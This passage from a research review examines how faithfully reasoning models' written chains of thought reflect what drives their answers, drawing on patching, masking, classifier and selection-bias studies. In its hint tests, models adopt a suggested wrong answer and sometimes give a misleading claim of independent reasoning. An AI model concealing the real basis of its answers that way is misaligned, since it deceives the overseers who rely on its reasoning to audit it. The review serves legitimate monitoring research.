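| Share of consequential steps, wrong answers (Du and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on or off | Final answer emission |

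Uncertainty management ranked near the top in both studies whenever the model finished its reasoning and reached a correct answer. The results for planning and computation were less consistent. With thinking on, uncertainty management came first on the two sets of AIME problems, while active computation came first on easier school problems.

By contrast, when the model with thinking off gave a wrong answer, it often seemed to settle on that answer only as it stated it, without building towards it in the earlier steps.

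A label can rank high even if most steps with that label don't matter. Only 1.8% of steps were consequential in the main test data for Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, and about 0.5% with thinking on. If 14% of steps manage uncertainty, as in Bogdan and colleagues' traces, and every consequential step is one of them, then at most roughly one in 28 uncertainty steps would be consequential at the 0.5% rate. Labels can help researchers choose which steps to test first, but they can't replace the test.

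### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Reading the full text might reveal more than a label does. Du and colleagues gave language models the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step from it, and asked them to estimate the step's advantage. They also trained the same models as "critics", using examples whose importance they had already measured.

Du and colleagues scored each judge and critic by how well it ranked consequential steps above the others. The score, PR-AUC, averages precision over the ranked list. A random ranking scores about 0.02 because so few steps are consequential. A perfect score of 1 is unattainable because the measured importance is itself an estimate. To find a realistic limit, the researchers used half of the continuations to predict the results from the other half, which gave a noise ceiling of about 0.6.

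The best judge without special training scored 0.065. Larger judges did better than smaller ones, but all were far below the ceiling. The trained critics improved on these judges mainly for responses with wrong answers. The table shows the range across critics on responses from the datasets used in training.

| Final answer | Critics' PR-AUC | Noise ceiling | Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | Noise ceiling |
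|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Correct | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 8–16% | 72% |

In wrong responses, the critics' most confident choices were almost as good as the measurements allowed. Du and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the step that states the answer is often consequential and is easy to recognise. The critics were much worse at finding the steps that led a model to a correct answer, which are usually the ones researchers most want to understand.

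This gap between wrong and correct responses depends on how a step's effect is measured. When Du and colleagues measured each step's effect on the probability of a correct answer, rather than of the model's original answer, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones, relative to chance. Their overall scores were even lower with this measure.

A critic's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing from the text. These critics learned from five sets of only 30 problems each, and a better one might find more. But even a better critic would probably be limited, because a step's advantage depends on what else the model might have written at that point, and a single trace doesn't record the alternatives. Two models could produce the same trace word for word, one because it almost always solves the problem this way and the other by luck. The same step could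 then have no advantage for the first model and a large one for the second.

This result is discouraging for researchers who hoped to judge faithfulness from the text alone. A critic may help them find a few suspicious steps in a wrong response, but to check a correct one they would still have to run the model again.

### Changing a step inside the model

Running the model again shows that a step matters, but not how the model uses the step's content. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* using activation patching, which replaces some activations in one run with activations from another.

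Their problems are chains of invented facts. For example, a prompt might say that Wug's teacher is Dax, Dax's friend is Blick and Mip's friend is Toma, then ask for the friend of Wug's teacher. The model writes "Step 1: Dax", "Step 2: Blick" and then its answer, Blick. In a second run, the prompt says that Wug's teacher is Mip, so the model writes "Step 1: Mip". The researchers then replace the first run's activations for "Dax" with the second run's activations for "Mip". The written word is still "Dax", but a model that uses the content of this step should now answer Toma.

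They also ran the usual text-editing test on the same steps, replacing the word "Dax" with "Mip" and letting the model continue. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on problems with two to six steps. The patching results are mostly for the model's eighth layer, out of 36.

| Change | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations at the step | 76.9% |
| Replace the word at the step | 88.2% |
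| Replace the activations for the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Insert the new activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Replace activations after the answer | 0% |

Replacing activations at the step worked almost as well as replacing them at the fact itself. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report about 96% of the achievable effect, although 76.9 out of 83 is 93%. The effect disappeared in later layers, which suggests that the model had already used the step's content by then.

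They conclude that text editing overstates how often a model relies on its steps. On the same items, 111 answers changed only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. The gap was 20.2 points for two-step problems and 6.6 for six-step problems.

Patching might instead understate the model's reliance. The researchers replaced activations one layer at a time, so the model could still get the original word from earlier layers. When the two names differed in length, the researchers could replace only part of the longer one. Even patching the fact in the prompt worked less often than editing its text, which suggests that patching misses some real effects. The true figure may well lie between the results of the two tests.

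The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps by this measure. Its patching score fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this as a sign that a weak model's written reasoning becomes decorative as problems get harder. But an answer counts toward the score only if the model completes all the remaining steps correctly after the change. A weak model could use the new content, make a mistake two steps later, and be scored as not using the step.

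These results come from a required format and a task where each step leads directly to the next. They show that a model can rely on the content of its written steps when a task is designed to require them. Every step has the same function, so the study can't show whether labels such as "plan" or "check" predict which steps matter.

### Do text links match causal links?

Lee and colleagues compared the links in ReasoningFlow with a causal measure from Bogdan and colleagues of how much a step depends on an earlier one. To compute it, researchers record the model's probability for each token in the later step, then block all attention to the earlier step and record the probabilities again. The score is the average change across the later step, on a logarithmic scale.

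If the text links reflect what the model uses, linked pairs of steps should have higher scores than other pairs. Lee and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B's traces for AIME problems. The scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that links each step to the steps just before it.

The nearest-step rule is a strong baseline because many steps do follow from the one before. In the pens trace, linking each step to the previous one would give six links, four of them correct. The links for "Wait, check" and "So £8" would be wrong because both steps refer to something further back. These longer links are the main reason to draw a graph, so a causal measure that can't find them adds little.

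#### If the links miss the mechanism

Lee and colleagues conclude that the structure of the text differs from the dependencies inside the model. If so, the links would still describe the written argument, but researchers couldn't use them to say what caused an answer.

ReasoningFlow also reports that in traces from reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps had no path to a final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. Lee and colleagues call the errors without a path "unused". If the links aren't causal, "unused" means only that the written argument for the answer doesn't rest on those errors. A failed attempt could still affect the answer, for example by leading the model to try a different method.

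#### If the masking measure is poor

The mismatch could also come from the causal measure. Bogdan and colleagues checked the masking scores against estimates from repeated continuations, which measure how much one sentence changes the chance of a later one appearing. The average correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because the estimates are noisy and include indirect effects, while masking is meant to isolate direct ones. Even so, these correlations are weak support for using masking to judge links from another source.

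Some mismatches could occur even if both methods worked as intended. For example, when a value is repeated, ReasoningFlow links its use to the place it was first stated, but the model may read it from a nearer copy. The score also counts changes in both wording and content, and a step's wording may depend mostly on the sentences just before it.

The links are another source of error because an automatic pipeline drew them. Missing and incorrect links would lower the apparent accuracy of any causal measure, although they would also affect the nearest-step rule.

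Liu and colleagues' low unfaithfulness scores are more favourable to text links, although their method probably favours the links by crediting them first.

The masking result therefore doesn't show whether text links are causal. A better test would use problems whose true dependencies are known. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's facts would be a good starting point, but each step in their problems depends on the one before, so the nearest-step rule would find every link between steps. The test would need branching problems, in which some steps rely on much earlier results. If masking failed to recover those known links, it would be a faulty measure. If it recovered them but still disagreed with carefully drawn human links on ordinary traces, Lee and colleagues' conclusion would be much stronger.

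### Can an intervention change the mechanism?

In all the masking and patching experiments, the intervention may change the process it is meant to reveal. In normal use, a model never has one sentence of its own reasoning blocked out, so it may behave differently when that happens. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of masking. Editing the text has a similar problem if the model detects a contradiction introduced by the edit.

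Predicting a specific new answer helps rule out the possibility that replacing the activations for "Dax" merely disrupted the model. A disrupted model might give a wrong answer, but it would rarely give the one that follows from "Mip". Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that at most 19% of their patches at any step changed the answer to something other than the predicted one. When they inserted activations for a name from an unrelated problem, the model gave that name as its answer in only 1–15% of cases.

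Even with this defence, the patch may change how the model gets its answer. A model might have two ways to reach an answer, one through its written steps and one directly from the question, which normally agree. When a patch makes them disagree, the model may follow the written steps. The experiment would then show that the written steps can determine the answer, but not that they did so in the original run.

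Repeated continuation largely avoids the objection. The model starts from text it wrote itself, with nothing masked or replaced, and every continuation is one it could have produced in ordinary use. But this method measures a step's total effect, including its effect through later steps. It can show that the check in the pens trace made £8 more likely, but not whether the model drew on the check directly when it wrote "So £8". Researchers still have to intervene to test that link.

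## Which data lets results be compared across models and studies?

Labelled traces make it easier to compare models within one study, because an annotator can apply the same rules to every trace. They help less with comparisons between studies, because two teams may divide traces at different points, score different subsets or measure faithfulness differently. These choices can change a model's score by more than the gap between two models. Free-form traces have the same problem, since a researcher still needs a rule for scoring them.

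To compare models within one study, a researcher has to give them the same tasks and apply the same rules to all their traces. To compare two studies, a reader also has to know that both teams used the same rules. Two measures of faithfulness have to be tested on the same traces, because differences between traces may otherwise look like differences between the measures.

### Three scores for the same free-form traces

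Young used three classifiers to score the same 10,276 free-form traces from hint tests on twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). In every case, the model had switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Each classifier labeled whether the trace acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer.

A program that searches for fixed phrases classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models, which voted on the traces the search missed, raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone classified 69.7% as faithful. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 94.8% with the search and panel together and 74.8% with Claude. Chen and colleagues' earlier figure of 39% came from a different prompt and another version of DeepSeek-R1.

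The size of the disagreement depended on the type of hint:

| Hint | Search and panel: faithful | Claude: faithful | Traces only search and panel accepted | Traces only Claude accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone's opinion) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model's supposed earlier answer) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
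| Unethical (improperly obtained information) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Grader (information about the grading) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

Young attributes the gaps to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. Suppose the pens prompt says that a professor thinks the answer is £10, and the model writes, "The professor suggests £10. Counting the groups myself, I also get £10." The search finds the mention of the professor and labels the trace faithful. Claude, which had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, would probably label the trace unfaithful because it gives the model's own count as the reason for £10.

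Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's reading seems better for a researcher who wants to know whether a trace shows why the model gave its answer. The model chose £10 only after the professor's opinion appeared in the prompt, so its claim of independence is misleading. A mention of the opinion may be enough for an auditor who needs only a reason to look more closely.

For sycophancy hints, the two classifiers mostly differed in strictness, even though their kappa was only 0.06. Claude accepted so many fewer traces that kappa could not have exceeded 0.064 with these totals, and the search and panel also accepted all but two of the traces that Claude did. Strictness doesn't explain the disagreement on metadata hints, where each classifier accepted many traces that the other rejected. For grader hints, the totals differ by only 2.9 percentage points, but the classifiers disagreed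 on 543 of 2,829 traces, or almost one in five. Young's conclusion that the choice of classifier barely matters for these hints is therefore true only of the average.

The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the search and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so it is uncertain how closely the two rankings agree.

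Using the same classifier for every model would not be enough to make the ranking fair. The study includes only the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer, which range from 554 to 1,308 per model, and the mix of hints may differ between models. At Claude's average rates, a model whose answers were changed only by other people's opinions would score about 54%, while one whose answers were changed only by unethical hints would score about 79%, even if both disclosed each type of hint equally often. Comparing models separately for each type would avoid this problem. The panel also read at most 4,000 characters of each trace, which could lower the scores of models that write long traces.

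Young's figures for the search alone are inconsistent. The rates for the twelve models average 74.4%, as reported, but the rates for the five hint types average about 82%. The panel therefore added either about 8 percentage points or less than 1. The comparison between Claude and the search with the panel isn't affected, because both breakdowns match the reported totals.

Young recommends applying at least two classifiers and reporting the range. This takes little effort and is better than reporting a single number, but without human labels readers can't tell which end of the range is closer to the truth.

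### Comparing models by their labelled links

A shared annotation scheme lets researchers compare how models organise their reasoning. Lee and colleagues did this with triplets, each made up of a step's label, a link and the label of the next step. In the pens trace, the link from "12 pens is 4 groups of 3" to "Wait, check" forms the triplet Reasoning, *verify*, Planning. They calculated what share of each model's triplets were of each kind, then compared models using Jensen–Shannon divergence:

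JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P and Q are the two models' distributions of triplets, and M is their average. The divergence is 0 if each kind of triplet is equally common in both models. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 if they have no kinds in common. If there were only two kinds of triplet, and one model used the first kind 44% of the time while the other used it 56% of the time, the divergence would be 0.010. A divergence of 0.083 would require shares of about 33% and 67%.

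Lee and colleagues found that two models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, differed by 0.083, while their reasoning counterparts, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, differed by only 0.010. They conclude that reasoning models organise their traces in similar ways even with different base models and training data.

Shares make models comparable even when one writes hundreds of steps and another only a few dozen. In Lee and colleagues' plots, however, the distributions grouped mainly by task, not by model. Mathematics traces had more chains of deduction, science traces more often reached the same conclusion twice, and debate traces moved from one plan to the next. If a researcher compared one model's mathematics traces with another's science traces, much of the difference would come from the tasks.

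The links also let researchers compare what models write about their own steps. Across the three reasoning models, 78.1% of the steps that a model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it was uncertain about and 45.6% of those it rejected. A researcher who searched for phrases such as "that seems right" could count the comments but would not know which steps they referred to.

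#### Could the annotator have made the models look alike?

Google's Gemini models labelled every trace, and their labelling mistakes could make different models look similar. Suppose they got a third of the triplets wrong, with the same mixture of errors for every model. If that mixture resembled the overall mixture of triplets, the measured divergence would be about 44% of the true one. The true values would then be about 0.19 and 0.023, both higher than reported, but the reasoning models would still be about eight times closer to each other than the other pair.

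Errors confined to reasoning traces could contribute more to the pattern. A triplet is wrong if its link or either of its step labels is wrong, so the pipeline's test scores suggest an error rate between a third and a half. Even if half the triplets in the reasoning traces were wrong and none in the others, a true divergence of 0.083 would fall only to about 0.021. Annotator error could therefore explain part of the similarity, but probably not all of it.

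The value for the models without reasoning training may be too high because these models wrote less. Qwen2.5-32B's traces on all the debate topics contain only about 1,000 links. If there were 50 equally common kinds of triplet, two samples of that size from the same distribution would differ by about 0.018 by chance. This is more than the difference between the reasoning models, but much less than 0.083.

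The human labels made from scratch cover only traces from an early version of QwQ, so they can't show whether the pipeline makes more mistakes on some models than on others. It would help to hand-label a few traces from each of the five models, and to relabel all the traces with a model from another developer.

### Step boundaries and required formats

Two studies can disagree about a trace just because they split it into steps differently. In the pens trace, the check makes up 25% of the steps under Thought Anchors and 50% under ReasoningFlow.

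Step boundaries can also distort a comparison within one study if the models punctuate differently. Suppose one model writes "Wait, check: 12 / 3 = 4, yes" and another writes "Let me check. 12 / 3 = 4. Yes." Cutting only between sentences gives one step for the first model and three for the second, while ReasoningFlow's finer cuts give three for both. Finer cuts make these two models easier to compare but require more decisions from the annotator.

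The number of steps affects some measures of faithfulness. In the unlearning test, for example, a trace passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer, so long traces pass more easily. If forgetting each step had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, a trace of 10 steps would pass 40% of the time and a trace of 30 steps would pass 79% of the time. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the share of steps that change the answer instead. This removes the automatic advantage of longer traces, but the score still depends on how the trace is divided into steps. For example, splitting an unimportant step in two lowers the share, even though the text of the trace is the same.

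A fixed format avoids these disagreements because the researcher sets the fields in advance, but some models handle a format better than others, as Fan found with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. If a model often fails to complete the fields, the researcher has to decide what to do with those responses.

Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. Two models use their written reasoning on 80% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, so both have a true score of 60%. Model X usually completes the form, while model Y rarely completes it on hard problems.

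| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Valid forms on easy problems | 100% | 100% |
| Valid forms on hard problems | 90% | 20% |
| Faithfulness if the researcher drops invalid forms | 61% | 73% |
| Faithfulness if the researcher counts invalid forms as unfaithful | 58% | 44% |

Y looks better under one rule and worse under the other, although the models are equally faithful. Researchers should report the number of invalid forms and the score under each rule, so readers can see how much the result depends on the choice of rule.

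### Scoring only the correct traces

Some researchers score only traces with correct answers, which can bias the result in the same way. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured this effect using arithmetic problems made of linked steps.

In Pan and Pan's experiment, a model first solves the original problem and then, in a separate run, solves a version that fixes one intermediate value at a new number. For the pens problem, the second prompt might state that there are 5 groups, which makes the right answer £10. Pan and Pan count the model as compliant if it gives this new answer.

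Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct, and A be 1 if the model is compliant on the edited problem. The effect of scoring only correct traces is

gap = P(A = 1 | C = 1) − P(A = 1) = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance is the share of problems on which the model succeeds both times, minus the share expected if the two results were unrelated. The bias is zero if the results are unrelated, or if the model solves every original problem, because then none are excluded. For a given covariance, the bias is larger for less accurate models.

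GLM-5.3 attempted the original and edited versions of 1,000 problems. It solved both versions of 299, only the original of 216, only the edited version of 208, and neither version of 277. Its compliance was therefore 507 out of 1,000 on all problems, but 299 out of 515 on those whose original version it solved.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy on the original | Compliance, all problems | Compliance, correct only | Gap (95% interval), points |
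|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

All four gaps are positive, but only two are statistically clear on their own. DeepSeek-V4-Pro drops from first to third when only correct answers count, but the top three scores are then within 1 point of one another, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal. Pan and Pan produce a large reversal in a simulation, where a model with 45% compliance overtakes one with 70%. For that to happen, a model that relies on its reasoning and has no shortcut must almost always answer wrongly, which seems unusual.

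Problem difficulty explains part of the bias. Models tend to get easier problems right and also comply more often on them. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of editable operations account for 42.8% of the gap. Pan and Pan don't attribute the rest to a particular cause. They counted missing or unreadable answers as non-compliant, and all four gaps shrank when they excluded those answers.

The formula holds for any two yes-or-no measurements, but the experiment is weaker evidence about faithfulness. Pan and Pan edit the problem rather than the model's trace, and the model starts over, so their compliance score measures whether the model can solve the new version. A model that can solve one version can often solve the other, so a positive gap would be likely even if the model never relied on its written steps. Repeating the experiment with edits to the trace would show how large the bias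 is for the tests that most studies use.

Pan and Pan also reviewed 18 papers and found several rules for choosing which traces to score. Bogdan and colleagues used correct traces for one set of questions and a balance of correct and incorrect traces for another. The main study of unlearning kept questions that the model answered the same with and without a chain of thought. This could lower measured faithfulness, because the model may need its trace least on those questions. Hint studies keep only the cases where the answer switches. Comparing scores across these papers therefore means comparing different sets of traces as well as different models.

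Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace whenever the test allows it. When it doesn't, researchers can at least report their exclusion rule and how many traces it removed.

### Whether gains on one measure carry over to others

If several tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun and colleagues checked this with three small open-weight models on science and logic questions. They sampled several traces for each question and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and scored it on every test.

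Sun and colleagues used Lanham and colleagues' four ways of altering a trace (early answering, an added mistake, filler and paraphrasing), along with the unlearning test and CC-SHAP. CC-SHAP was too slow for training, so they used it only for evaluation.

| Training target | Evaluation | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A test that alters the trace | A different test that alters the trace | 96 of 144 (67%) |
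| A test that alters the trace | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | Tests that alter the trace, and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

If training had no systematic effect, about half the cases would improve by chance, so the tests have something in common. But they are not interchangeable, because training on the added-mistake test made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because the added-mistake test rewards a changed answer and the paraphrasing test rewards an unchanged one. A model that reacts to any edit would do well on the first and badly on the second.

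Sun and colleagues also conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target, because its gains carry over more consistently. The counts offer little support for this. The last row leaves out one configuration, a Llama model that learned by imitation on the logic questions, because it performed unusually badly, but the row above includes it. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the study with full results. Adding the missing configuration from its tables would change 47 of 55 to 48 of 60, or 80%, slightly below the 83% for transfer in the other direction.

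Some of the shared improvement may come from training in general. In Sun's thesis, accuracy on the science questions rose in every configuration, whichever test the researchers used. Training on the filler test raised the filler score on these questions by an average of 0.018, while training on early answering, paraphrasing or unlearning raised it by 0.020. Training a model on randomly chosen traces would show how much of this gain is unrelated to faithfulness.

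The confidence intervals in the thesis don't settle this question. They cover two combinations of model and dataset, and in each one 43 of 50 changes are clearly different from zero. But some of those changes are negative, and the intervals account only for the choice of test questions, so a second training run could give different results.

Unlearning is so slow that few researchers could use it for large comparisons, even if it were the best measure. Sun reports an average of 20 minutes per question on an A100 GPU, compared with about 0.04 seconds for early answering or filler. At that speed, testing twelve models on 500 questions each would take 2,000 hours on one GPU. The method also works poorly on mathematics and code, because making a model forget a number or an operator in one step may disrupt unrelated calculations. Many existing labelled traces are about mathematics, so researchers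 can't easily use this test to check them.

Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because, as Young found, the results depend heavily on how researchers identify an acknowledgement. Their study therefore can't show whether training on any of these measures makes a model more likely to acknowledge hints.

### Access to the full traces

Researchers can apply the same annotation scheme to two models only if they can obtain the same kind of text from both. They can run an open-weight model themselves and record every token. With a closed model, they depend on what the developer provides, which may be a summary of the reasoning trace or only the answer.

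| What the researcher has | What the researcher can study |
|---|---|
| Final answers | Whether answers change when the problem changes, as in Pan and Pan's experiment |
| A summary of the trace | The main ideas in the summary, but not reliable counts of steps, checks or corrections |
| The full trace | Labels, links, and whether the model acknowledged a hint |
| The full trace and a way to continue from edited text | The effect of changing or removing a step |
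| The model's weights | Probes, masking, patching and unlearning |

Comparing a full trace from one model with a summary from another could be misleading. A summary of the pens trace might say "The model worked out that 12 pens cost £8" and leave out the check, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't check its work. If a summary in a hint test omits the professor's opinion, a researcher can't tell from it whether the model or the summariser left it out.

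Lee and colleagues studied only open-weight models and acknowledge that closed ones, such as Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o1, might behave differently. They expect most other reasoning models to have similar structures, because the ones they tested do. Three models are a small basis for that prediction, particularly when all three are open-weight.

Researchers also decide whether to share the traces they collect. Young published the models' full outputs and each classifier's label for every trace, so anyone can apply a fourth classifier and compare it with the other three. Pan and Pan published their totals but not the models' responses, so readers can check the arithmetic behind the gaps but can't rescore the answers under a different rule.
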